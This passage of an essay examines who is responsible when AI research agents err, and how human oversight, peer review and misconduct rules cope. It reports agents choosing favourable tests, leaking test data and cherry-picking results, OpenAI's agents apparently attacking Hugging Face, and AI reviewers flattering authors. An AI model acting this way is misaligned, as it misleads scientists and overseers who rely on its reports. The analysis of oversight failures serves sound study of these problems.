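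This seems right about blame for a single event, but the agent did not draw lots. A model with this tendency may pick weak strains nearly every time, in every laboratory that uses it. King calls this danger the industrialisation of error, meaning that one defective model can repeat the same hidden mistake in thousands of results. If 300 laboratories ran a similar test, drawing lots would probably mislead none of them, whereas the model could mislead most. Bad luck can excuse the first laboratory, but not a company that ignores reports of failed replications and never looks for a pattern.

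Existing institutions may also fill only part of the gap. A law that made the company pay without proof of fault would compensate the families, but it would not give them an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that deflationists and people who expect new laws to solve the problem both pay too little attention to forms of responsibility other than liability.

### Taking responsibility voluntarily

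Maximilian Kiener accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI leaves gaps in responsibility, and asks whether people can close them at will. He argues that a person can make herself answerable for harm an AI causes, even after it has occurred, by declaring that she will answer for it, much as a patient gives permission by consenting.

In the careful laboratory, the principal investigator could take responsibility by telling the families that she will answer for the result, opening her records to them, correcting the paper and pressing the company to find out why its model selected those strains. The families would then have someone to question, which would close much of the moral accountability gap. The culpability gap would remain, because taking responsibility would not make her blameworthy, just as confessing does not make an innocent person guilty.

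In the Hastings essay, Hosseini and Resnik say that people who could not check an agent's work would not be fully responsible for its errors. In their later paper with Pennock, they still want a human to take responsibility for that work. Separating duties from blame, as Resnik and colleagues do, helps to reconcile these views. A scientist can accept the duty to answer for a result and still have an excuse that reduces her blame if the result is wrong.

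The weakness of Kiener's proposal is that nobody has to volunteer. The model company could decline, and a laboratory could press its most junior member to step forward. In the original laboratory, volunteering would also be unnecessary, since the principal investigator has to answer for the paper anyway. Trystan Goetze's idea of moral entanglement, which *The Accountability Horizon* lists among attempts to bridge the gap, relies less on goodwill. He argues that people who design a system are so closely connected to it that they ought to take responsibility for what it does, even when they are not at fault. That would give the company a duty to come forward, but would not by itself create a penalty for refusing.

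### A responsibility map for the patient example

Research groups can avoid some of these difficulties by deciding who is responsible before the agent runs. King argues that responsibility should depend on control over the action, knowledge of the risk or the ability to foresee it, the capacity to prevent harm, and formal duty. He thinks it is too simple to hold whoever presses the final button responsible for everything. He wants every autonomous research system to have a responsibility map that states who authorises and monitors experiments, who can suspend the system, who verifies its conclusions, who investigates failures and reports incidents, and who is legally and ethically accountable.

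A map for the original laboratory and the hospital might look like this:

| Task | Who does it | Why | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise experiments | Principal investigator | She controls the laboratory's work. | Whether approving a tool that suggests drugs also covers its plate designs |
| Monitor the agent | Tool builder | She can read the log. | Whether someone with a stake in the agent's success should do this |
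| Suspend the agent | Tool builder or student | They are present during the runs. | Whether a student would dare to stop a run his supervisor wants |
| Warn of known faults | Model company | It hears from many users. | Whether a paragraph in the documentation is enough |
| Verify the conclusions | Principal investigator | She decides whether to submit. | Whether she can do so without reading the code |
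| Approve use in patients | Ethics committee | It has a formal duty to protect them. | Whether it may rely on one published paper |
| Investigate and report failures | University | It can obtain the records. | Whether it will be frank about its own staff |
| Compensate patients | Hospital, at first | It gave the treatment. | Whether it can recover the money from the university or the company |

Someone filling in the map's row on verification would have had to ask who was going to read the script. The row on failures would have shown the second laboratory which office to write to, and a warning might have reached the hospital sooner.

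But King lists his four criteria without ranking them, and here they point to different parties. The company knew the most about the fault, and the principal investigator had control over the paper. The hospital could have prevented the harm most easily, by waiting until another laboratory had repeated the result. The ethics committee had the clearest formal duty towards the patients. A lawyer for any of these parties could accept the map and argue that a criterion pointing to another party should count most.

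*Deviant Machines* (2026) applies similar criteria, but it allocates only the duty to prevent harm and leaves blame and legal liability open. It argues that a victim who could have protected itself did not necessarily have a duty to do so, and the same reasoning applies to others. The student could have laid out one plate himself, but this alone did not make it his job. Whether he had such a duty depends on how burdensome it would have been, what resources he had and what his role already required. The ethics committee has a much weaker excuse, because protecting patients was already its job.

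A map therefore mainly closes the active responsibility gap. The careful laboratory could have drawn one and followed it fully, and the patients would still have died. But a map can affect blame indirectly. A person who has agreed in writing to check how an agent selects its samples can hardly say later that she did not know anyone had to check.

### Naming a verifier for each contribution

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes that papers declare which kinds of work an AI did, such as suggesting the hypothesis, designing the experiment, analysing the data or writing the code. Standards would also specify which human is responsible for verifying each contribution. Under such standards, someone would have been responsible for verifying the data analysis in the original paper, which nobody had checked.

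Naming a responsible person is of little use if that person can't do anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends assigning responsibility only where control exists. The person needs the authority to stop the action, access to the relevant information, the tools to change something and the time to do it. Otherwise, responsibility goes to whoever happens to be closest, which in the original laboratory was the student. The group could have given him the power to stop the submission, or made the principal investigator the verifier and given her time to read the code. Either change would also help satisfy the tracing condition, which requires a link from an outcome to a person who understood the system.

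The finished paper is not enough to check research done by AI. Mo cites Luo and colleagues, who studied two open-source systems that automate research and found that the systems chose favourable tests, let test data leak into training, misused measures of success and selected results after the fact. People who read only the final paper could easily miss these faults, and they needed the logs and code to detect them.

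But logs can be too long to read. Mo imagines an agent that explores 10,000 configurations overnight, and suggests checking everything automatically, having people inspect samples and flagged items, and fully reviewing high-stakes claims. Sampling works well for common faults. If 1% of 10,000 steps are wrong, a verifier who reads 100 of them at random has about a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake. If a single step ruins the result, as when the script dropped the control wells, her chance of seeing it is 1%. A paper that names her as the verifier should therefore also specify what she read. For a finding that doctors may use, she would have to check at least every step that removed data.

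### Records among agents

Naming the people responsible becomes harder when AI agents pass work to other agents. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect research tasks to move between people and agents at different institutions. They work at Google DeepMind, which develops such agents. They propose infrastructure to assign credit and track accountability and liability, and suggest that agents may need reputations that others can verify cryptographically.

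Suppose the careful laboratory's agent had hired another company's agent to choose the strains. With a reliable record, investigators could establish causal responsibility by finding out which system made the choice, on whose instructions and for whom. The record might also serve as a kind of sanction, since laboratories could refuse to hire agents with a history of false findings, and the agents' operators would lose business. But unless the record also followed the operator, an operator could abandon an agent with a bad record and launch a nearly identical one under another name. The families would still need a person to talk to, so each agent's entry should name the organisation responsible for it.

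Such records could help most by making errors foreseeable. One laboratory could not have known that the model picked samples that suited its hypotheses. But if 300 laboratories recorded which samples their agents chose and whether the results later held up, somebody could compare the records and notice the pattern. After that, neither the company nor a laboratory that let the model choose its strains could plead ignorance.

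## What human oversight requires and how well it works

A responsibility map can name the person who monitors an AI research agent, but that person also has to be able to catch its mistakes. In the invented project, the tool builder worked beside the agent and the principal investigator read the draft, but the script still dropped the eight control wells. Whether human oversight helps depends on when people step in and what they can see and do at that point.

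### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

People can approve each step before an agent takes it. If the tool builder had made her agent ask before it excluded any data, someone would have seen a request to drop eight wells. People can also watch the agent as it runs and stop it if something looks wrong. Or they can review only its finished output, as the principal investigator did.

Requiring a person's approval before an agent acts can prevent mistakes, but it takes away much of the speed that makes agents attractive. Monitoring an agent as it works is faster, but people can't stop a problem they haven't noticed. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week when OpenAI found out that its own agents had probably carried it out. Reviewing finished work takes the least effort, but it happens last, and the reviewer may see only what the agent put in the paper.

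Developers design many research agents so that people review the finished work. Emami and colleagues list 19 systems they consider representative. Seven take human feedback mainly on the finished output, four between phases of the work, and four on the research plan or its steps. Only the other four are designed mainly to let people steer or interrupt them during a run.

Emami and colleagues also tested whether an agent would ask for help. They gave an agent based on GPT-5-mini ten research tasks, each running from an idea to a report. When they gave it a tool for questioning the user and encouraged it to use the tool, it asked one question. It made assumptions instead, even when it could not get a resource it needed. When they told it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions, and its average score fell to 0.24, from 0.39 without the tool.

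The software, not a person, answered every question with a standard message to continue, so the experiment doesn't show how much good answers would help. Ten tasks with one small model are also not much evidence. But the results suggest that approval has a drawback even when nobody thinks about the requests. A busy scientist who clicks "yes" 92 times would add little more than the standard message did.

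A laboratory can avoid this by requiring approval only where a mistake would be hard to undo or notice later, for example before the agent heats a reactive mixture, discards data or submits a paper. It can monitor long runs and simply review work that is easy to redo, such as a paragraph of the draft.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have demanded "meaningful human control" over lethal force. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to explain what this phrase means, and argues that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has no information that would give them a reason to refuse.

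Their account extends Fischer and Ravizza's theory, on which a person controls a decision if it comes from a process of her own that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that process and set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
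- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which whether someone knows something depends partly on what they would believe if the facts were different. A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room because it would show a lower number if the room were colder. A model that sorts wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture does not track the animals, because it would give the same answer if a husky replaced the wolf in the same snow.

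A self-driving laboratory illustrates both conditions. King defines it as a laboratory that chooses, carries out and analyses physical experiments by itself within a set domain. Suppose one is searching for a solid electrolyte, a material that carries ions through a battery without liquid. It mixes powders, heats them, measures how well the product conducts ions and picks the next recipe. The researchers want a material that conducts ions well and that a factory can make, and they want to avoid poisoning anyone.

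If a recipe conducted ions badly, the laboratory would try another, so it tracks the first reason. But it would keep improving the best conductor even if that material were impossible to manufacture, and it would repeat a recipe that gave off a toxic gas unless someone had installed a sensor and a rule for stopping. It might also fail to respond to a surprising fact. Bisht and colleagues, who use the search for electrolytes as their running example, write that an unexpected measurement should sometimes change a scientist's view of how the ions move, but that current systems discard it as noise.

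*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses a distinction by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio to describe the general problem. A system may follow people's immediate intentions perfectly, such as "make this sample", and still fail to serve the longer-term reasons for them. Someone who checks only whether the laboratory follows its instructions would miss this failure.

Researchers can sometimes fix a failure of tracking by changing the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. Similarly, the battery laboratory could avoid stocking ingredients that give off toxic gas. A chemist could then be in control even while asleep at home, because this account does not require her to be near the machine or to make each decision.

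Tracing can fail even if everyone involved is competent. Suppose a laboratory's software engineer knows that the conductivity readings are unreliable when a sample has cracked, but assumes that the chemists check for cracks. The chemists know they will have to answer for the paper, but they trust the readings. Nobody both understands the system and feels responsible for the result, as tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation with programmers and military commanders. They also hold that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do their job properly, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult.

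Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, adapts the two conditions to scientific knowledge. A method must respond to the standards of its discipline, and at least one scientist must be able to use those standards to explain how the method produced its result. Biologists can do this for each step of the polymerase chain reaction, the usual way of copying DNA. This is harder when a neural network analyses brain scans. A psychiatrist can explain why she chose to measure the thickness of the cortex, but she may not understand a feature that the network constructed.

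Humphreys feared that machine learning would push people out of the centre of science because they cannot understand what the models learn. Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic, since scientists can still control other parts of the process. Ratti treats control as a matter of degree. This suits laboratories better than a yes-or-no test, because most will understand some parts of their systems but not others.

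Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify in this account whose reasons should count, and they acknowledge that people may accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a system meets it. A company that funds the battery laboratory might care mostly about patents, while the technicians might care mostly about the gas. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is to blame because he is in control of the weapon. Similarly, a laboratory could have full control of its agent and use it for worthless research.

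### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs competence, information, time and the authority to refuse. Nobody in the invented laboratory had all four.

People can lose the skills they need for oversight without anyone noticing. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to handle rare and difficult failures while taking away the practice that would prepare them. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, see the same problem in automated laboratories. Lotz and Wenzel add that anyone who has never designed an analysis cannot judge whether an agent's analysis is right. There is already some evidence of lost learning from a study by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Emami and colleagues, in which dependence on AI coding assistants reduced people's understanding of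 the concepts involved. A laboratory could protect these skills by having students do some analyses by hand, though this would use up some of the time the agent saves.

An overseer also needs the right information, and an agent's explanation of its own work may not provide it. Lotz and Wenzel cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which language models followed social biases but left them out of their stated reasoning. Linking each step to something a person can look up is more useful. Ferber and colleagues did this in a system that advises cancer doctors. It consults image-analysis models and databases and gives the source for each part of its answer, so a doctor can check one doubtful step without reconstructing all the reasoning.

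Time is often the scarcest of the four. Lotz and Wenzel observe that an AI-assisted search can return 10 to 50 references in ten minutes, and somebody still has to read them. At an hour each, that takes 10 to 50 hours. A supervisor who allows one afternoon for it is in effect deciding to leave most of the papers unread.

Overseers need formal authority to intervene, and they need to be able to use it without fear of punishment. If a student is allowed to stop a run but is reprimanded for every false alarm, he will probably let the next doubtful run continue.

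When any of these is missing, oversight becomes nominal. The person named on the form as responsible has no realistic chance of changing the outcome. This can be worse than having no overseer, because other people become less careful. The student stopped asking about the points missing from his graphs after the tool builder reassured him.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns most of these needs into legal duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

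- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not explicitly mention giving them time, though "support" could cover it.

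Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The duties therefore do not yet apply in clinical pathology, although Lotz and Wenzel write that the Act already requires human oversight there.

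Even then, Article 14 will not apply to most research, because the Act has research exemptions and many research tools outside those exemptions are not high-risk. Scientists can still use the article as a checklist.

### Automation bias

Article 14 warns about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having evidence against it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. All of them had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments.

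Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced ones. Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the scans with wrong suggestions. No patient depended on these readings, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual.

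Programmers also overlook errors in text that reads well. Kabir and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Twelve programmers then compared some of the answers with ones written by people, and overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. The 52% error rate comes from an old model and is a poor guide to current ones. The 39% figure is less dated because people have changed less than the models have, but it comes from only twelve participants.

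Better models may also make errors that are harder to see. Language models that cannot search the web sometimes invent references. According to Lotz and Wenzel, this becomes rarer once a model actually searches. But with current models that search the web, between a quarter and half of the citations pointed to a real and relevant source that did not support the claim. Somebody has to read the source to find this kind of error, whereas anyone can find out in seconds that a paper does not exist.

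Adding a person to an AI system does not always improve the result. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that required making a decision, as oversight does.

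How well people and AI did together depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached only 69%. Apparently, the people who were good at the task knew when to overrule the AI, while the others overruled it when it was right.

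These experiments mostly tested short tasks, and Emami and colleagues suspect that teams of people and AI would do better if researchers put more effort into designing the teams. Still, the result is a reason to choose overseers who know the subject. A principal investigator who understands why the rim of a plate distorts readings can add to an agent's analysis, while a manager who must approve it without that knowledge may only make it worse.

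### More output than reviewers can check

Suppose a conference receives 100 manuscripts written by AI, of which 30 are wrong. Its reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones and reject no sound ones. They therefore reject 18 manuscripts and accept 82, of which 12 are wrong. The table shows how these results change with the number of manuscripts or the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. In every row, 30% of the submissions are wrong.

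| Manuscripts | Wrong ones caught | Papers accepted | Wrong papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 82 | 12 (15%) |
| 100 | 90% | 73 | 3 (4%) |
| 1,000 | 60% | 820 | 120 (15%) |
| 1,000 | 20% | 940 | 240 (26%) |
| 1,000 | 96% | 712 | 12 (2%) |

If submissions grow tenfold and reviewers remain as accurate, the share of accepted papers that are wrong stays the same, but their number rises from 12 to 120. Someone reading a single paper may not notice a difference, but researchers in the field will have ten times as many wrong papers to find and refute. Reviewers are unlikely to remain as accurate if each has ten times as much to read. If they catch only 20% of the wrong papers, about a quarter of the accepted ones will be wrong. They would have to catch 96% of the wrong papers to keep the number accepted at 12.

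The assumption that reviewers reject no sound papers is optimistic. If they also rejected a fifth of the 70 sound papers in the first example, 12 of the remaining 68 papers would be wrong, or 18%. Stricter reviewing improves the literature only if reviewers can tell sound papers from wrong ones.

Real conferences are under similar pressure. Emami and colleagues report that the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR received 10.4 times as many submissions in 2024 as in 2014, and that the number of reviewers did not keep pace. A later check found 100 invented citations in 51 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. ACL, a conference on language technology, flagged more than 100 accepted papers in 2026 for citing literature that does not exist. These are a small share of accepted papers, but invented citations are among the easiest errors to check for, and reviewers who miss them probably miss subtler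 faults more often.

Something similar may be happening with software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Human review is one likely bottleneck, though these figures don't measure how much of the difference it explains.

Checking the tool instead of each result can save reviewers time. Lotz and Wenzel compare this to a laboratory analyser, which staff validate against reference standards and then use without checking every reading. This works because the analyser always does the same job, whereas an agent gets a new one each time. The agent's developers can validate its parts, such as a model that analyses images, but someone still has to judge whether it combined them sensibly.

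### Sakana's AI Scientist

In 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and its academic partners tested whether papers from a largely automated system could get past human reviewers. Their AI Scientist generates ideas, searches the literature, writes and runs code, and writes up the results. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI, but not which.

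One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that had not worked. The team withdrew it, as it had promised to do whatever the outcome, because scientists had not yet agreed on standards for such work. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) published the study in *Nature* on 26 March 2026.

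Nobody edited the papers, but people built the system, chose the workshop, gave the system its theme and picked out the most promising outputs at each stage. They also read many finished papers to choose the three for submission. One criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. Yamada and colleagues argue that this selection only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with others. The selection did not change the text of the three papers, but reviewers who received all the papers would presumably have accepted a smaller share of them. The trial therefore tested an AI system combined with human judgment about which of its papers to submit.

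Some of the system's internal checks are weaker than they may sound. The system moves from one early stage to the next when its code beats a baseline on measures that a language model chose. Another model looks for problems in each experiment, but its instructions are never to criticise a lack of statistical rigour, because the system deals with that later. The system repeats some experiments with different random starting points, but this would not correct a badly chosen measure.

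The team also reviewed the three papers and judged none good enough for the main ICLR conference, which accepts 32% of submissions, compared with 70% at the workshop. The system's common faults include naive ideas, code that does not do what the paper claims, duplicate figures and inaccurate citations. In one inaccurate citation, described in The Decoder's *AI generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal*, the system credited a type of neural network from 1997 to a 2016 work by someone else. Yamada and colleagues expect better models to remove many of these weaknesses, but note that confident errors have been hard to eliminate.

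### Agents4Science

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference organised by Stanford University and the company Together AI, went further by making AI systems both the main authors and the reviewers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), whose own system had a paper reviewed there, explains that the reviewers were based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The organisers taught them the task with sample reviews from ICLR 2024. People could take part in the research, and authors filled in a checklist of what the humans and the AI had each done.

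Human reviewers also read some of the work. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), the organisers' own report, mentions papers that these reviewers considered technically correct but uncreative. It also reports invented references and AI reviews that flattered the authors. But the organisers found that AI reviewers can catch some technical problems, and they suggest using AI reviewers to check papers before submission or to assist human reviewers.

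Agents4Science does not show how good AI-written research is in general, because people who submit to such a conference are likely to be enthusiasts. But the organisers published the papers, reviews and checklists, so anyone can look for mistakes that the AI reviewers missed. The Sakana team, by contrast, could choose what to submit from a set of papers that outsiders never saw.

### AI systems as checkers

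AI reviewers are an obvious way to address the shortage of human reviewers because they don't run out of time. ICLR already offers authors an AI review when they submit, and lets them decide how to use it. Relying on AI reviewers requires knowing which errors they will miss.

The Sakana team built an Automated Reviewer and compared its decisions with ICLR's decisions on real papers. For a human baseline, the team used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions. The Automated Reviewer and the human committees both had a balanced accuracy of 66%. Balanced accuracy is a common measure that averages the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected.

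But they reached that 66% by making opposite kinds of errors. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected and rejected 17% of those that ICLR had accepted. The human committees accepted 17% of the papers that the other committee had rejected and rejected 52% of those that the other committee had accepted. The two sets of papers differ, and a rejected paper is not necessarily wrong. Even so, a conference that replaced its reviewers with the Automated Reviewer would let far more weak papers through, although its balanced accuracy would look the same.

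Other AI reviewers have also been lenient. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own review program was more lenient than the human experts, and at Agents4Science some AI reviews were flattering. Leniency is a serious fault in a filter for AI-written papers, because the filter's main purpose is to reject papers.

A second checker also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the example with 100 manuscripts, human reviewers let 12 wrong papers through. Suppose an AI reviewer also catches 60% of wrong papers, independently of which ones the human reviewers catch. It would catch about seven of the 12 and leave five. If it found only the errors that people find anyway, all 12 would remain. The same reasoning applies when one model checks another, or when a system combines several reviews from the same model, as the Automated Reviewer does with five.

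Bisht and colleagues give two reasons to expect shared errors. First, a critic inside an agent chooses among the underlying model's answers, so it can't select a good idea that the model didn't produce. Second, when they asked 12 leading models from four providers to suggest scientific hypotheses, the suggestions were similar in meaning. This suggests that using a checker from another company does not by itself make the checker independent, although the test covered only proposing ideas, and models that propose similar ideas may still notice different mistakes.

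A checker that works differently from the AI it checks is more likely to be independent of it. The proof checker Lean does not share a language model's error patterns, and neither does a repeat of the experiment on a fresh plate. Where no such check exists, a laboratory can at least measure how much an AI reviewer adds. It could insert 40 known errors into old papers, give the papers to both the AI and its own staff, and count the errors that only the AI finds. If the AI found 24 errors and the staff found 22 of the same ones, the AI would have added two, and its 60% detection rate would be a poor measure of its value to that laboratory.

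## When unchecked AI output becomes misconduct

Publishing an AI's mistake is not necessarily misconduct, even if better oversight would have caught it. A finding of misconduct can end a career, so investigators usually have to establish what the scientist knew and did, not only that the paper was wrong.

### Degrees of fault

An honest error is a mistake made despite reasonable care. A negligent author takes less care than a reasonable researcher would, perhaps because the risk of error never occurred to her. A reckless author knows about the risk and publishes anyway, without caring about it. An author acts knowingly if she is aware that what she publishes is false, and intentionally if she aims to publish something false.

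The main US rule is *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), issued by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which funds much of the country's biomedical research. The rule defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research. Fabrication is making up data or results. Falsification includes changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is taking someone else's ideas, results or words without credit, which is close to what Buckmaster suspected in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

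The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for findings of research misconduct* (2024) adds three conditions. The act must depart significantly from accepted practice in the field, the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the evidence must show that the allegation is more likely true than not. Negligence is not enough, so a careless author can publish something false without committing misconduct. ACRP's *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct* (2026) notes that institutions must apply the rule to any allegation they receive on or after 1 January 2026.

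HHS had required the same degrees of fault since 2005 but had never defined them. Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*, a law firm's summary, gives the new definitions. Acting intentionally means aiming to carry out the act, acting knowingly means being aware of the act, and acting recklessly means being indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

### One invented reference, five degrees of fault

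Suppose the agent's draft in the invented project claims that the antihistamine reaches infected tissue at the concentration used on the plates, and cites a 2019 study. The study does not exist. The language model made up the title and added the names of real pharmacologists. The principal investigator submits the paper with the reference in it. Readers see the same false sentence in each version below, but her fault differs.

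| Degree of fault | What she knew and did | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | She asked a coauthor who is a pharmacologist to read the study. He falsely told her that he had read it and that it supported the claim. | Her request and his reply |
| Negligence | She assumed that the agent copied its references from a database, and never looked at the list. | No record of a check, and no record that anyone had warned her |
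| Recklessness | She had found two invented references in the agent's previous draft, but submitted this one without checking any. | Her corrections to the previous draft |
| Knowledge | She searched for the study, realised that it did not exist and left it in because the deadline was that evening. | Her search history, or a message to a colleague |
| Intent | She told the agent to make up a study because reviewers would ask for one. | The prompt |

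Under the US rule, only reckless, knowing or intentional acts can amount to misconduct. For the principal investigator, the most important distinction is therefore between negligence and recklessness, and it depends on whether she knew of the risk. HHS first proposed to define recklessness as acting "without proper caution despite a known risk", but the final wording requires indifference. Suppose she knew that the agent sometimes invents references, checked five of the 40 in the draft, found them genuine and submitted the paper. She probably did not take proper caution, but she was not indifferent, so she is less likely to be found reckless under the final wording. Epstein Becker Green's *Redline of the Final Rule Revising the PHS Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) indicates that HHS also dropped a proposed definition of honest error, so universities have to decide for themselves how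 much care an honest mistake requires.

If a finding of misconduct requires that authors knew of the risk, it can reward them for not reading the warnings, but ignorance is becoming hard to believe. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) cites earlier estimates that language models made up between 30% and 69% of the references they produced on biomedical topics. But Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from search tools built for academics and found that such tools almost never invent one, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to check each citation. An author who relied on one of these tools could more plausibly say she saw no risk. A university could prevent most arguments about what its staff knew by telling them in writing which tools invent references.

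*HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct*, a summary by another law firm, Crowell & Moring, suggests that the definition of recklessness could make supervisors more accountable too. A laboratory head who signs a paper knowing that her student never checks the agent's references is indifferent to a known risk, even if she never uses the agent herself.

An invented reference may fall outside the US definition of misconduct, however reckless the author was. Fabrication means making up data or results, and a citation in an introduction is arguably neither. The case for calling an invented reference fabrication is stronger in a systematic review, which pools the findings of earlier studies and so uses those studies as its data. Presenting interviews written by an AI as the words of real participants is clearly fabrication, as both speakers at the Kozminski University debate agreed when asked.

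Omitting the eight control wells in the original project is more likely to count as misconduct than the reference, because omitting data can be falsification. The principal investigator was at most negligent, because she did not know that the agent had written its own outlier rule. The tool builder did know, so a misconduct investigator would have to ask her whether she had realised that the rule might discard good readings. If she had, and let the agent run anyway, she was probably reckless. If she had not, she was negligent, and the university could not find misconduct under the US rule even though the paper's main result was false.

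### European rules

The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which the academies' federation ALLEA last revised in 2023, also prohibits fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. It goes further than the US rule by listing hiding the use of AI in drafting a publication as an unacceptable practice. Its four principles (reliability, honesty, respect and accountability) do not specify a degree of fault, so universities and national bodies have to decide what degree is required when they investigate someone.

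In May 2026, the European Commission published the third version of its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), which builds on these principles. According to the guidelines, researchers are responsible for checking all references, the content of what they cite and any AI-written summary of it. Humboldt University of Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines* reports that the new version emphasizes these checks more than the previous one did.

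Negligence is enough to fail this standard, so the principal investigator fails it by not looking at the list. But the guidelines are not binding, and she faces no consequences unless her university or funder has adopted them. The US rule, by contrast, attaches serious consequences to a narrow set of acts. The two approaches could support each other. If a university adopts a written duty to check references, it can more easily show that an author who ignored the duty departed from accepted practice and knew the risk.

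### An audit of 2.5 million papers

Topaz, a data scientist at Columbia University, and his colleagues tried to find out how many invented references had reached the biomedical literature. They took 2,471,758 freely available papers that had entered the PubMed Central archive between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. These contained about 126 million references, of which 97 million carried a PubMed identifier, which is unique to each article.

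A program looked up each identifier and compared the article's real details with those in the reference. Filters then removed mismatches caused by formatting, and a language model set aside references whose titles were just garbled versions of real ones. One paper, for example, cited "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", which was probably a shortened version of a much longer title about people with intellectual disabilities. The program searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as an ordinary error if the program found the work under another identifier, and as a fabrication if the work was in none of the four.

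Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one paper in 880. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, reports that 2,564 of these papers had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of affected papers thus rose tenfold. The twelvefold increase in most headlines seems to refer to the number of references instead.

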